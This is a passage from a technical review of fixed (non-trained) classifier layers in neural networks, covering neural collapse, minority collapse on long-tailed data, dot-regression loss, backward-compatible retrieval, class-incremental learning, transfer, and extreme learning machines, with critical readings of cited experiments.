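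Tan and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. The simplex separates the classes better, but it incurs a larger weight-decay penalty because its vectors span 96 dimensions. Weight decay on two successive layers in effect penalizes the sum of the singular values of their product. For 97 unit vectors, that sum is 13.9 on a circle and 96.5 in a simplex. When the logits have a scale of 1, the loss is 0.236 higher on the circle. The circle therefore has the lower total of loss and penalty once the penalty strength exceeds about 0.003 (0.236 divided by 82.6, the difference between the two sums).

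The scale of 1 in this example is unrealistic, because neither arrangement then gives the correct answer a probability above 3%. At a scale of 10, the simplex gives it 99.6% and the circle only 8%, since neighbouring answers on the circle are less than 4 degrees apart. The difference in loss is then 2.5, and the penalty has to be ten times stronger for the circle to have the lower total loss. The calculation therefore explains the preference for a circle less well than Tan and colleagues suggest, although several earlier studies of modular addition had also found circles.

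Tan and colleagues' account of training is more directly relevant to fixed classifiers. The class vectors first settle into a plane. The gradient for a feature vector is always a combination of the class vectors, so it then pulls the input vectors into the same plane, where they form a circle. The network adds correctly on pairs of numbers it has not seen only after this happens. A fixed simplex would block the first step, because its gradients span 96 dimensions throughout training, but Tan and colleagues did not train a network with a fixed classifier. The feature extractor might still build the circle in an earlier layer and spread it out afterwards. Comparing a fixed simplex with a fixed 97-sided polygon whose classes are in the right order would show how much this extra step delays generalization.

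## Fixed classifiers on data with unequal class sizes

Learned class vectors move toward a simplex only if the classes have about equal numbers of training examples, and in most real datasets they don't. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) give two examples in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. In Places2, a set of scene photographs, the largest categories have about eight times as many images as the smallest. In OntoNotes, a text dataset used to train programs that label parts of speech, the ratio can exceed one hundred. A fixed simplex keeps its shape whatever the class sizes, so it might do better than a learned classifier on such data.

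### Minority collapse

Fang and colleagues analysed a version of the unconstrained features model in which some classes are common and the rest are rare. They proved that the class vectors of the rare classes converge as the ratio of common to rare class size goes to infinity. In their numerical solutions, these vectors move closer together as the ratio grows and are identical above a certain finite ratio. In this state, called minority collapse, the network gives all the rare classes the same probability for every input, so it can't tell them apart even on its training images.

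They then trained VGG and ResNet networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three, five or seven of the ten classes common. On CIFAR-10, the rare class vectors of a VGG13 merged at about the predicted ratio, but those of a ResNet-18 merged only at much higher ratios. With seven common classes, the ResNet-18's rare class vectors merged only at a ratio of 5000, which leaves one image per rare class. The usual benchmarks for unequal data have ratios between 10 and 256, so a ResNet trained on them probably has rare class vectors that are too close together but still distinct.

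Rare classes also suffer from having few images, which no classifier can change. To separate the two problems, Fang and colleagues kept five or six images in each rare class and gave each common class either the same number or a thousand times as many. Accuracy on the rare classes was lower when the common classes were larger. It was below 10% in some networks because they assigned many images from rare classes to common ones.

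Repeating images from the rare classes during training improves accuracy on those classes. A VGG11 trained on Fashion-MNIST, with five common classes each 1000 times the size of a rare class, correctly classified 20.3% of the rare-class test images without repetition and 57.2% with it. Fang and colleagues chose the best of four repetition rates by test accuracy, which biases the second figure upward. The best rate was never 1000, which would have made the classes equal in size.

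### Pull and push on the class vectors

The merging follows from the gradient for the class vectors. Summed over the training set, a step against the gradient moves w_k in the direction

Σ_{images of class k} (1 − p_k) x − Σ_{all other images} p_k x

Yang and colleagues call the first sum the pull and the second the push. Suppose an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. If every class has 5,000 images, the pull adds up 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500 feature vectors, and the push adds up 0.1 × 45,000 = 4,500. If five classes keep 5,000 images and the other five have 5 each, the pull on a rare class shrinks to 4.5 feature vectors, while the push is still 2,502. Any two rare classes share 25,015 of the 25,020 images that push each of them, so their class vectors move in almost the same direction.

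However, a shared push doesn't close the gap between two class vectors, because it moves both equally. For two rare classes A and B with the same probabilities, the p_k cancel, and the gap w_A − w_B changes by the sum of A's feature vectors minus the sum of B's. With five images per class, this change is tiny, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the gap, can outweigh it.

In the unconstrained features model, where λ_W and λ_x are the penalties on class vectors and features, a short calculation gives the point at which this happens. Let each rare class have n of the N training images, and let both gaps be small. Per unit of training time,

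- the gap between the class vectors grows by n/N times the gap between the class means, and shrinks by λ_W times itself;
- the gap between the class means grows by 1/N times the gap between the class vectors, and shrinks by λ_x times itself.

The gaps can therefore grow only if

n > N² λ_W λ_x

With equal class sizes, this becomes the condition for a simplex of nonzero length. With ten classes, 5,000 images in each common class, λ_W = 0.01 and λ_x = 0.00001, the rare classes merge if each has fewer than 23 images when three classes are common, 64 when five are, and 125 when seven are. The effective penalties in real networks differ from these, so only the trend is meaningful. This trend agrees with the experiments of Fang and colleagues, in which merging started at a lower ratio of common to rare class size when more classes were common and when weight decay was stronger.

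### The optimum with a fixed simplex

Fixing W stops this process because the gap between the class vectors can no longer shrink. Yang and colleagues prove that the solution to the simplified problem is then full collapse for any class sizes. They limit the length of each feature vector but leave it otherwise free. With W fixed, the loss is convex in the features and is lowest when each feature vector points along its class vector, as with equal class sizes. Each training image is a separate problem, so the class sizes affect only how many copies of each class's problem there are.

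The theorem is true but weak because it assumes that each image's features can be optimized independently, so it treats a class with five images exactly like one with 5,000. In a real network, all images share the same weights, and the common classes supply most of the gradient for those weights. The theorem also covers only training images, and the features of five training images reveal little about where the features of a new image from the same class will fall.

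### The dot-regression loss

With learned class vectors, the push keeps features of different classes apart. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed simplex makes it unnecessary and propose a loss with only a pull, the dot-regression loss. If m is the product of the preset lengths of the class vector w_c and the feature vector x, the loss is

(w_c · x − m)² / (2m)

When the feature vector x has its preset length, this loss equals (m/2)(1 − cos θ)², where θ is the angle between x and the correct class vector w_c. Mettes and colleagues used the same loss, apart from the factor m/2, for their class vectors on a sphere. The step for x is (1 − cos θ) w_c, which always points along w_c.

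Yang and colleagues give two reasons to prefer it. The first is that the push in cross-entropy can move features in the wrong direction. If x lies close to a wrong class vector w_1, the cross-entropy step is roughly w_c − w_1, which is not the direction of w_c. But when x points along w_1, subtracting w_1 only shortens x. Once x is rescaled to length 1, as in their experiments on small datasets, a step along w_c − w_1 and a step along w_c both turn x toward w_c.

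The other reason is a theorem that near the solution, dot regression converges at least as fast as cross-entropy does with any constant learning rate. The proof compares upper limits on the remaining distance for the two losses, which can't establish that cross-entropy is slower. The theorem is contradicted by an example with ten classes, vectors of length 1, a learning rate of 1, and a feature vector 10 degrees from its class vector with equal logits for all wrong classes. One step followed by rescaling reduces the angle to 9.85 degrees with dot regression and to 5.5 degrees with cross-entropy. Dot regression is slow here because its pull, like that of the loss of Mettes and colleagues, is nearly zero close to the class vector.

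This weakness may be useful when class sizes are unequal. The images that already lie near their class vectors come mostly from common classes, and a loss that gives them almost no weight lets the other images contribute a larger share of the gradient. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also set the length of class k's vector to N/(K n_k), where n_k is the number of images in the class. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance of 0.01, class sizes fall from 5,000 images to 50, so the lengths rise from about 0.25 to 25. The length enters the dot-regression loss only as the factor m, so this change amounts to weighting each image by the inverse of its class size, a standard remedy that also works with a learned classifier.

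### The experiments of Yang and colleagues

In the standard long-tailed benchmarks, class sizes fall steadily from common to rare in the training set, while all classes are equally frequent in the test set. Yang and colleagues trained versions of a ResNet-32 on long-tailed CIFAR-10 to separate the effect of the classifier from that of the loss. The column headings give the imbalance. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. Accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs, and the reported variation between runs is at most half a percentage point.

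| Mixup | Classifier and loss | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 | Equal sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Learned, cross-entropy | 66.1 | 71.0 | 77.1 | 87.4 | 93.4 |
| No | Learned, weighted cross-entropy | 66.8 | 72.1 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 93.1 |
| No | Fixed simplex, cross-entropy | 60.4 | 72.9 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 92.6 |
| No | Fixed simplex, dot regression | 68.4 | 73.0 | 78.4 | 86.9 | 92.9 |
| Yes | Learned, cross-entropy | 67.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 87.7 | 93.6 |
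| Yes | Learned, weighted cross-entropy | 68.5 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Yes | Fixed simplex, cross-entropy | 60.6 | 67.0 | 77.2 | 87.0 | 93.3 |
| Yes | Fixed simplex, dot regression | 71.9 | 76.5 | 81.0 | 87.7 | 92.0 |

Without Mixup, fixing the classifier and changing nothing else gained 1.9 points at an imbalance of 0.01 and 2.4 at 0.02. At 0.005, the most unequal dataset, it lost 5.7 points, or 6.4 compared with the weighted loss, although avoiding minority collapse should have helped most there. With Mixup, the fixed simplex with cross-entropy did worse than the learned classifier in every column. It lost 5.8 points at 0.01 but only 0.3 on equal classes, so the larger loss comes from Mixup and imbalance together.

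Dot regression and the new lengths made the fixed simplex competitive again. In their main results, Yang and colleagues report gains of 4.6, 3.7 and 2.4 points over unweighted cross-entropy with Mixup at the three strongest imbalances. The gains fall to 3.4, 2.6 and 1.7 points against weighted cross-entropy, which is the fairer baseline because the class-vector lengths also weight the images. The table has no row for a fixed simplex with weighted cross-entropy, so the results don't separate the contribution of the new loss from that of the weighting.

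Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) and STL-10, at three levels of imbalance each. Over all four datasets, the average gain was 2.0 points for the ResNet and 1.1 for a 150-layer DenseNet. The DenseNet gained nothing on CIFAR-100, with differences of −0.2, +0.2 and −0.1. More than half of its total gain came from SVHN, where the learned classifiers got only 40 to 49% right, which is strange because SVHN is normally easier than CIFAR-10.

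On ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet, the lead depended on the length of training. The network was a ResNet-50.

| Epochs | Learned, cross-entropy | Fixed simplex, dot regression | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34.6 | 41.8 | 7.2 |
| 120 | 41.9 | 43.2 | 1.3 |
| 150 | 42.5 | 43.8 | 1.3 |
| 180 | 44.3 | 44.7 | 0.4 |

Yang and colleagues explain that a learned classifier needs time to spread its class vectors, whereas a simplex starts fully spread. The results fit this explanation, but they also mean that the fixed simplex mostly saves training time here. A learned classifier trained for twice as long was 2.5 points better than a fixed simplex trained for 90 epochs.

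The method also gained 0.6 to 0.8 points on a balanced task, classifying 200 bird species with networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Part of the benefit on long-tailed data may therefore be unrelated to class sizes.

### Letting the simplex rotate

Yang and colleagues chose the orientation of the simplex at random, reasoning that a large network can align its features with any direction. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) object in *Feature Directions Matter* that a fixed orientation can hurt accuracy on new images. In their experiments, and in those of *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* by the same group, different orientations of the same simplex gave different test accuracy.

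As a remedy, Gao and colleagues insert a trainable rotation R between the feature extractor and the simplex M, so that the logits are M^T R x. Ordinary gradient descent on R would soon turn it into a matrix that also stretches. They therefore train an unrestricted square matrix C and compute R as the matrix exponential of C − C^T, which is always a rotation because C − C^T is antisymmetric. In two dimensions, for example, the exponential of the matrix with rows (0, −a) and (a, 0) is a rotation by the angle a.

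This classifier fixes only the angles between the class vectors and the vectors' lengths. R is a junction layer restricted to rotations, and it restores the rest of the freedom that a fixed simplex removes. For 2,048 features, R has 2,096,128 degrees of freedom, slightly more than the 2,048,000 weights in a learned ImageNet classifier.

Its published accuracies at an imbalance of 0.01 are 84.7% on CIFAR-10 and 53.1% on CIFAR-100, against 76.5% and 45.3% for a fixed simplex, as listed in *Space Alignment Matters* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2025). Not all of this gain of about eight points can be attributed to the rotation, because at test time Gao and colleagues also subtract from each logit the logarithm of that class's share of the training images. At this imbalance, the correction raises the rarest class's logit by 4.6 relative to the most common class's, which counteracts the network's bias toward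 common classes. The same correction works with a learned classifier. The two sets of results also come from different papers, so other training details may differ.

### Features that don't line up with their class vectors

Wang and colleagues noticed that on long-tailed data, class means and class vectors point in noticeably different directions. To work out how this affects errors, they assume that both form perfect simplexes, one of them rotated so that every class mean is at an angle α to its class vector. They also assume the same small random noise as Papyan and colleagues, under which the chance of an error shrinks roughly as exp(−β/σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. The rotation multiplies β by at most cos² α, so an angle of 30 degrees reduces β by at least a quarter, and 45 degrees by at least half.

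This is because the rotation shrinks the average margin between a class and its competitors by a factor of cos α. Some margins may widen, but at least one does not, and the narrowest margin determines how often errors occur. The premise is idealized, because classifiers trained on long-tailed data don't form a simplex and rare classes scatter more than common ones.

The theory suggests penalizing the angle between each class mean and its class vector by adding the average of 1 − cos(angle) over classes as a loss term. The other two remedies that Wang and colleagues propose change how the class vectors are updated, so they don't apply to a fixed classifier. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-32, averaged over three runs. The figures for the fixed simplex without the extra term match those that Yang and colleagues published. ARB and GLMC both use a learned classifier.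 ARB is a loss that rebalances the pull and push on the class vectors, and GLMC combines blended images with a consistency requirement.

| Classifier and training | CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | CIFAR-100, 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, cross-entropy | 70.1 | 75.4 | 78.3 | 38.5 | 42.1 | 48.1 |
| Learned, with angle term | 71.9 | 76.3 | 79.3 | 39.9 | 44.3 | 49.2 |
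| Fixed simplex, dot regression | 71.9 | 76.5 | 81.0 | 40.9 | 45.3 | 50.4 |
| Fixed simplex, with angle term | 73.0 | 79.0 | 82.3 | 41.6 | 46.3 | 50.9 |
| Learned, ARB | 79.6 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 44.5 | 47.2 | 52.6 |
| Learned, GLMC | 83.4 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 50.8 | 55.9 | 61.1 |

The angle term improved the fixed simplex by 0.5 to 2.5 points. This gain is surprising because dot regression already does nothing but pull features toward their class vectors. The angle term probably helps because its pull fades much more slowly near the target than that of dot regression.

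### How much of the gain comes from fixing

Other groups have found smaller gains than Yang and colleagues. In *Neural Collapse To Multiple Centers For Imbalanced Data*, Yan, Qian and colleagues (2024) reran the method with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR and found it only slightly better than plain cross-entropy, and worse in a few settings. They conclude that minority collapse is "one but not the only problem". Koromilas and colleagues also found only a small gain on CIFAR-10, and a small loss on CIFAR-100. Kasarla and colleagues reported larger gains, but they placed the simplex after a trained linear layer.

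The features of different classes can also merge even when the class vectors stay apart. *Geometry of Long-Tailed Representation Learning* (2025) derives conditions under which the feature centres of rare classes move closer together or coincide. Fixing the last layer as a simplex counteracts this on the training images, but the network may still have too few images of a rare class to learn what it looks like.

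Yan and colleagues' own method keeps a fixed classifier but gives each rare class several perpendicular directions instead of one. They argue that ambiguous images have features near the average of all the class vectors, so the classifier labels them almost at random. Suppose that 10% of these images belong to a common class, 30% to a medium-sized one and 60% to a rare one. With one direction per class, a third of them get the right label. If the rare class has four directions and the others have one each, 47% do. The gain comes from guessing the rare class more often, much as the correction by class share does. Yan and colleagues report that the method performs comparably to established ones with learned classifiers, which the plain fixed simplex did not.

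Learned classifiers with a better loss or training recipe also beat the fixed simplex. On ImageNet-LT, Wang and colleagues report 44.7% for the fixed simplex and 52.8% for ARB, both with a ResNet-50. A learned classifier trained with cross-entropy and a late switch to weighting by class size reached 47.1%. These methods differ in more than the classifier, but they show that learned class vectors are not what limits accuracy on long-tailed data.

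Fixing the classifier therefore explains little of the benefit by itself. In the only experiment that isolates it, the effect ranged from a gain of 2.4 points to a drop of 6.7, depending on the imbalance and on Mixup. Fixing helps mainly by making dot regression possible, since a loss that only pulls features toward their class vectors needs those vectors to be fixed. A fixed classifier with dot regression was 0.8 to 3.4 points better than a learned classifier with weighted cross-entropy at imbalances of 0.02 or stronger. Running a fixed simplex with the same weighted cross-entropy would show how much of that gain is due to the loss.

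## Fixed classifiers when models are updated, extended or transferred

On long-tailed data, fixing the classifier by itself changed accuracy by only a few points in either direction. But accuracy doesn't measure how useful the features are when engineers later replace the network, add classes to it or reuse it for another task.

### Replacing a model behind a search system

A visual search system, such as one that recognizes faces, runs a feature extractor over a large collection of images, called the gallery, and stores the feature vectors. To identify a new photo, called the query, it computes the photo's feature vector and finds the closest stored ones. When engineers replace the feature extractor, the stored vectors no longer match the new ones, because separately trained networks orient their features differently. The engineers then have to run the whole gallery through the new network,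 which is called re-indexing. This takes a lot of computation for a large gallery, and is impossible if privacy rules kept them from storing the original images.

*CoReS* (Biondi, Pernici and colleagues, 2021) avoids this step with a fixed simplex that has more vectors than the first model has classes. Each class keeps its vector in every later model, and new classes take unused vectors. The unused vectors stay in the softmax as virtual classes, as in Regular Polytope Networks. Each new model trains on all the old and new data, without using the previous model.

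They compare this with backward-compatible training (BCT), which freezes the old model's learned classifier and trains the new features to work with both that classifier and a new one. Because BCT freezes a different classifier at each upgrade, the third model is aligned with the first only through the second.

A new model counts as compatible with an old one if searching the old gallery with the new model's queries gives better matches than searching it with the old model's queries. The table shows how many pairs of models met this criterion. The test images always come from classes that are missing from the training data.

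| Training data | Upgrades | Pairs of models | Compatible, reserved simplex | Compatible, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 45 | 23 | 5 |
| Faces of 10,575 people | 9 | 45 | 26 | 4 |
| Pedestrians seen by several cameras | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The reserved simplex is clearly better when there are many upgrades. But the test counts any improvement, however small. After one upgrade on CIFAR-100, the accuracy of deciding whether two pictures show the same class was 0.60 with the old model alone, 0.61 with new queries and the old gallery, and 0.65 after re-indexing. So the compatible features gave only about a fifth of the improvement that re-indexing gave. With 6,000 test pairs, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 0.006, so some pairs of models may pass or fail the test by chance.

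The gain was larger on a collection of museum artworks, where accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.65 without re-indexing and to 0.69 with it. With BCT, accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.54 when new queries were matched against the old gallery.

The reserved vectors are only one cause of compatibility. Over 20 runs with nine upgrades, an average of 51% of the pairs were compatible when every model started from the same random weights, 45% when each started from different random weights, and 38% when each continued from the previous model's weights. The standard deviations were around 10 points, so only the last difference is convincing. Varying the number of reserved vectors from 100 to 10,000 made no consistent difference.

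### Logits as shared coordinates

A classifier whose weights are a simplex of K vectors in K − 1 dimensions turns features into logits by rotating them and stretching them all by the same factor. The angle between two feature vectors therefore equals the angle between their logit vectors, so searching by angle gives the same results with features as with logits.

The networks in these experiments also have a trained junction layer in front of the simplex, so under SGD they train almost exactly like a network with a learned classifier. An ordinary network with spare outputs should therefore be about as compatible if the system stores its logits, minus their average, instead of its features. Biondi and colleagues did not test this in 2021.

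*Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) uses the logits or centred softmax outputs of ordinary, independently trained networks as representations. Their coordinates already match because each output stands for the same class in both networks. The paper reports results competitive with specialised methods, and substantial improvements when there are many updates. The method also improved compatibility between networks downloaded from a public repository. This is strong evidence that compatibility doesn't require a fixed classifier here and comes mostly from the shared class numbering.

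Without reserved outputs, adding classes changes the average that centring subtracts and so turns the old class directions. For a model that grows from C to C' classes, the cosine of this turn is

√( (C−1)/C · C'/(C'−1) )

which gives 5.8 degrees for a step from 50 to 100 classes and 17.5 degrees for a step from 10 to 100. Ricci and colleagues undo it by dropping the logits of the new classes and centring the rest again. The drawback is that features get as long as the list of classes. For a landmark collection with 81,313 classes, a gallery of 760,000 images would need more than 200 gigabytes, so Biondi and colleagues had kept only the 512 largest entries of each vector.

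Ricci and colleagues also explain why matching directions help. Suppose the features of each class scatter around its direction on a sphere, and their average has length r, which is closer to 1 for tighter classes. The expected cosine between an old and a new feature vector is then r_old · r_new times the cosine between the two class directions. If r is 0.8 in the old model and 0.9 in the new one, the expected cosine for two images of the same class rises from 0.64 between two old features to 0.72 between an old and a new one. For two different classes out of 100, it moves from −0.0065 to −0.0073, slightly further apart. The result holds only on average and only for classes with a direction of their own. Search systems usually handle classes that were missing from training, whose features can land in different places in each model.

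### When the old model is fine-tuned

Engineers often have only the new data and a few stored old examples, so they continue training the existing model. In *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026) prove that features learned with a fixed simplex classifier are compatible on average if the features of each class cluster more tightly with every update. But their experiments show that the simplex doesn't ensure compatibility during fine-tuning. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 in 16 steps, storing 20 old images per class, and combined cross-entropy with a contrastive loss that keeps each image's new feature vector close to its old one.

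| Weight of cross-entropy | Weight of contrastive loss | Compatible pairs | Average search accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 41.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 34% | 48.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 47.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 96% | 43.0 |

With cross-entropy alone, the fixed simplex gave no compatible pairs, while a learned classifier with the same stored images gave 4% compatible pairs and an average accuracy of 44.9. The contrastive loss alone, which doesn't involve the classifier, gave the most compatible pairs. The paper's explanation is that cross-entropy aligns only the class averages and soon becomes small, so it misses finer relations between old and new features.

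The simplex has a clearer advantage when engineers replace the fine-tuned model altogether. One run had seven training steps and two replacements, each with a ResNet-18 pre-trained on more classes. With the simplex and both losses, 95% of the pairs were compatible, and average accuracy was 68.1. The methods with learned classifiers had no compatible pairs and accuracies around 36, because they had nothing in common with the replacement. In another run, the replacement had 384 features instead of 512, so these methods couldn't compare old and new vectors. Stored logits would also solve the problem of different lengths, but this paper doesn't test them.

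### Adding classes to one model

In class-incremental learning, a network learns a few classes at a time and has to recognize all those it has seen so far. Networks tend to forget old classes as they learn new ones, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. A learned classifier usually gains a vector for each new class, and the old vectors shift as the network learns the new classes.

In *Class-incremental Learning with Pre-allocated Fixed Classifiers*, Pernici, Bruni and colleagues (2020) fixed the classifier in advance as a simplex with enough vectors for future classes. They trained both classifiers on the new images and a small store of old ones. The table gives average accuracy over all classes at the end of training, across ten runs. Permuted MNIST scrambles the digits' pixels differently for each step.

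| Data | Stored images | Learned, expanding | Fixed simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST in five steps | 100 | 80.1 ± 3.3 | 82.3 ± 2.2 |
| Permuted MNIST | 100 | 64.2 ± 2.9 | 81.4 ± 2.1 |
| Permuted MNIST | 1,100 | 93.5 ± 0.4 | 94.6 ± 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 31.7 ± 2.2 | 31.8 ± 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,100 | 66.9 ± 0.5 | 67.4 ± 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,400 | 33.8 ± 0.6 | 33.8 ± 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,600 | 51.8 ± 0.6 | 51.8 ± 0.6 |

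The fixed simplex does much better than the trainable classifier only on permuted MNIST with few stored images. This task is artificial, and the paper offers no specific explanation for the result. On CIFAR the two perform about equally well, although the old class vectors move only in the trainable classifier. The number of stored images matters far more than the choice of classifier, so most of the forgetting probably happens in the feature extractor.

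In Pernici and colleagues' ablation, reserving extra outputs hardly affected the fixed simplex but lowered the learned classifier's accuracy, although they conclude that it hardly affects either. On CIFAR-100 with 5,600 stored images, going from 100 to 1,000 outputs changed the fixed simplex's accuracy from 51.8% to 51.4%. The learned classifier fell from 51.8% to 48.6%, far more than the variation between runs. A likely reason is that an output without images is only pushed away from other classes' features and never pulled toward features of its own class, so the unused vectors drift in similar directions, as in minority collapse. Fixed vectors can't drift, so engineers who use them don't have to guess the number of future classes accurately.

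An alternative is to let the simplex grow. *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025) adds new corners as classes arrive, and *Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse* (2025) also builds the simplex in stages. The old vectors then have to turn slightly, by 5.7 degrees when going from 10 to 11 classes and by 0.6 degrees when going from 100 to 101.

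### Presetting regions for whole tasks

Tang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Global Pre-fixing, Local Adjusting*, preset a direction for each training step instead of each class. With five steps, these directions form a simplex, with 104.5 degrees between any two. A contrastive loss pulls the average feature of each step toward that step's direction. It also limits how far the classes within the step can spread, so that they form a smaller simplex in their own region. A distillation loss keeps the features of stored images close to those the previous model produced.

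Their ablation on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images separates the two additions:

| Added to the contrastive baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.6 |
| Preset regions | 67.3 |
| Distillation | 67.9 |
| Both | 70.6 |

The preset regions contribute 1.7 points alone and 2.7 on top of distillation. The baseline's accuracy varies by about 1.4 points between runs, so the 1.7-point gain could be chance. The ablation doesn't separate the effect of the preset directions from that of the limit on spread. On harder data the whole method gained little, with 14.3% against 13.9% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and it lost 0.6 points on a set of deliberately difficult photographs. Tang and colleagues suggest that a preset region becomes crowded when each step brings many similar classes. They use the simplex only as a target for the features and train an ordinary linear classifier afterwards.

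*Divide-and-Conquer for Enhancing Unlabeled Learning, Stability, and Plasticity* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for partly labelled data in which the simplex again has a supporting role. One loss pulls features toward preset simplex vectors, some reserved for future classes, while a separate classifier makes the predictions. In the ablation, all three components improved accuracy, and the method for guessing missing labels improved it most. On CIFAR-10 with 30 labels per class, the full system had a higher average accuracy over the five steps than an earlier method built on the same base (79.7% against 77.3%), but a lower accuracy after the last step (70.4% against 76.4%).

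In continual learning, the features of old classes drift away from preset classifier vectors. *When Neural Collapse Fails to Route* (2026) therefore corrects the classifier's decisions rather than proposing a new way to build a simplex.

### Transfer to other datasets

Tiomoko Ali, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Models Trained with a Fixed Random Classifier Transfer Better*, trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on ImageNet with either a learned classifier or one fixed as a randomly rotated simplex. They then fine-tuned each network on seven other datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

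| Data | ResNet-50, learned | ResNet-50, fixed | ResNet-101, learned | ResNet-101, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet itself | 75.25 | 76.72 | 79.20 | 77.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.56 | 89.33 | 87.93 | 88.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.59 | 62.33 | 59.86 | 62.38 |
| STL-10 | 60.03 | 63.73 | 56.32 | 65.17 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.10 | 94.40 | 95.56 | 95.02 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 40.50 | 48.32 | 46.47 | 53.17 |
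| Flowers | 38.05 | 60.30 | 37.09 | 57.03 |
| Textures | 29.09 | 40.90 | 28.24 | 34.68 |

Both networks gain on flowers, textures and pets, by 6 to 22 points. Tiomoko Ali and colleagues also compared the fixed simplex with a network that explicitly removes correlations between features during training, and the simplex was up to 19 points better.

They attribute the gains to tighter classes, which they say help most when the new data differ greatly from ImageNet. The table fits this explanation poorly. The fixed simplex was slightly worse for both networks on house numbers, which are very unlike ImageNet photographs, although the paper describes its advantage on such data as consistent. The paper also counts pets as distant data, but ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds.

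The accuracies are also strangely low. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet normally exceeds 90% on the pet and flower datasets after fine-tuning, and STL-10 consists of ImageNet pictures. The fine-tuning recipe must have lost most of the benefit of pre-training, so the table may show which network does better under a bad recipe. The paper reports no repeated runs, but the gains on flowers are too large to be chance. They may still shrink or vanish with a recipe that works.

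Its mathematical argument doesn't settle the question either. It shows that a random linear layer, unlike a non-linear one, adds no extra dependence on how each class's features scatter. But a learned classifier is also linear, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to transfer worse.

### Do collapsed features lose useful detail?

Hui and colleagues' two-class example suggests that neural collapse, which makes classes tight on the training data, hurts transfer to other tasks, since features that have collapsed to two points can't distinguish ten classes. Harun and colleagues cite the tunnel effect hypothesis, according to which the deeper layers of a network increasingly compress features, which hurts performance on unfamiliar kinds of data. Ricci and colleagues found that logits vary more within each class than softmax outputs do, and they note that earlier work links such variation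 to better transfer.

On the other side, *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) cites work in which measures of collapse correlated with how well pre-trained networks transferred. Those researchers, however, measured collapse on the new dataset, where tight classes are clearly useful, whereas Hui and colleagues worried about collapse on the original training data. According to the 2026 paper, classes need to be tight only along the directions that affect a decision. When a classifier picks the nearer of two class means, only scatter along the line between the means causes errors, so features can vary in all other directions and keep detail that another task may need.

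After fine-tuning, Tiomoko Ali and colleagues measured a scatter of 0.01 on the flower dataset with the fixed simplex and 0.16 with the learned classifier. These values aren't divided by the distance between class means, so shorter feature vectors alone could lower them. They also give little information about how much detail the ImageNet training had preserved.

Fixing the classifier may not change how much the features collapse. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, features collapsed about equally with learned and fixed classifiers, so both would lose detail. A fixed classifier more plausibly affects transfer through the arrangement of its class vectors. For instance, Haney and Lavin's bird features transferred better when the preset vectors reflected visible attributes.

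## What happens when the features are fixed instead

A fixed classifier often costs little accuracy because the feature extractor can take over its work. The opposite design freezes the feature extractor and trains only the classifier, and a linear classifier can't compensate in the same way. Take four pictures with two features each. The pictures at (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to class A, and those at (0, 1) and (1, 0) to class B. Let g be the logit of A minus the logit of B. Since g is a weighted sum of the two features plus a constant,

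g(0, 0) + g(1, 1) = g(0, 1) + g(1, 0)

No linear classifier can get all four pictures right, because the left side would have to be positive and the right side negative. If the classifier is instead fixed at the class vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the feature extractor can learn to output (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, which classifies all four correctly.

### Random features with a trained last layer

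Adding features can let a linear classifier separate classes that it could not separate before. In the example, a third feature could be max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1), which is 1 for the picture at (1, 1) and 0 for the others. Then x_1 + x_2 minus twice the third feature is 0 for class A and 1 for class B, so a linear classifier can separate them.

An extreme learning machine generates such extra features at random. As *Fast, simple and accurate handwritten digit classification* (2014) describes it, the network has one hidden layer, usually much larger than in an ordinary network, whose random weights never change. Only the output weights depend on the data, and one calculation finds them. If X holds the hidden layer's outputs, with one column per training example, and Y holds the labels as 0s and 1s, ridge regression gives

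W^T = Y X^T (X X^T + cI)^(−1)

where c is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. *Integer-Only Operations on Extreme Learning Machine Test Time Classification* (2026) puts the speedup over backpropagation at about a thousand times. It also restates a theorem that with as many hidden units as training examples, and a smooth activation function, the classifier can fit the training set exactly. Like Hardt and Ma's construction, the theorem covers only the training examples.

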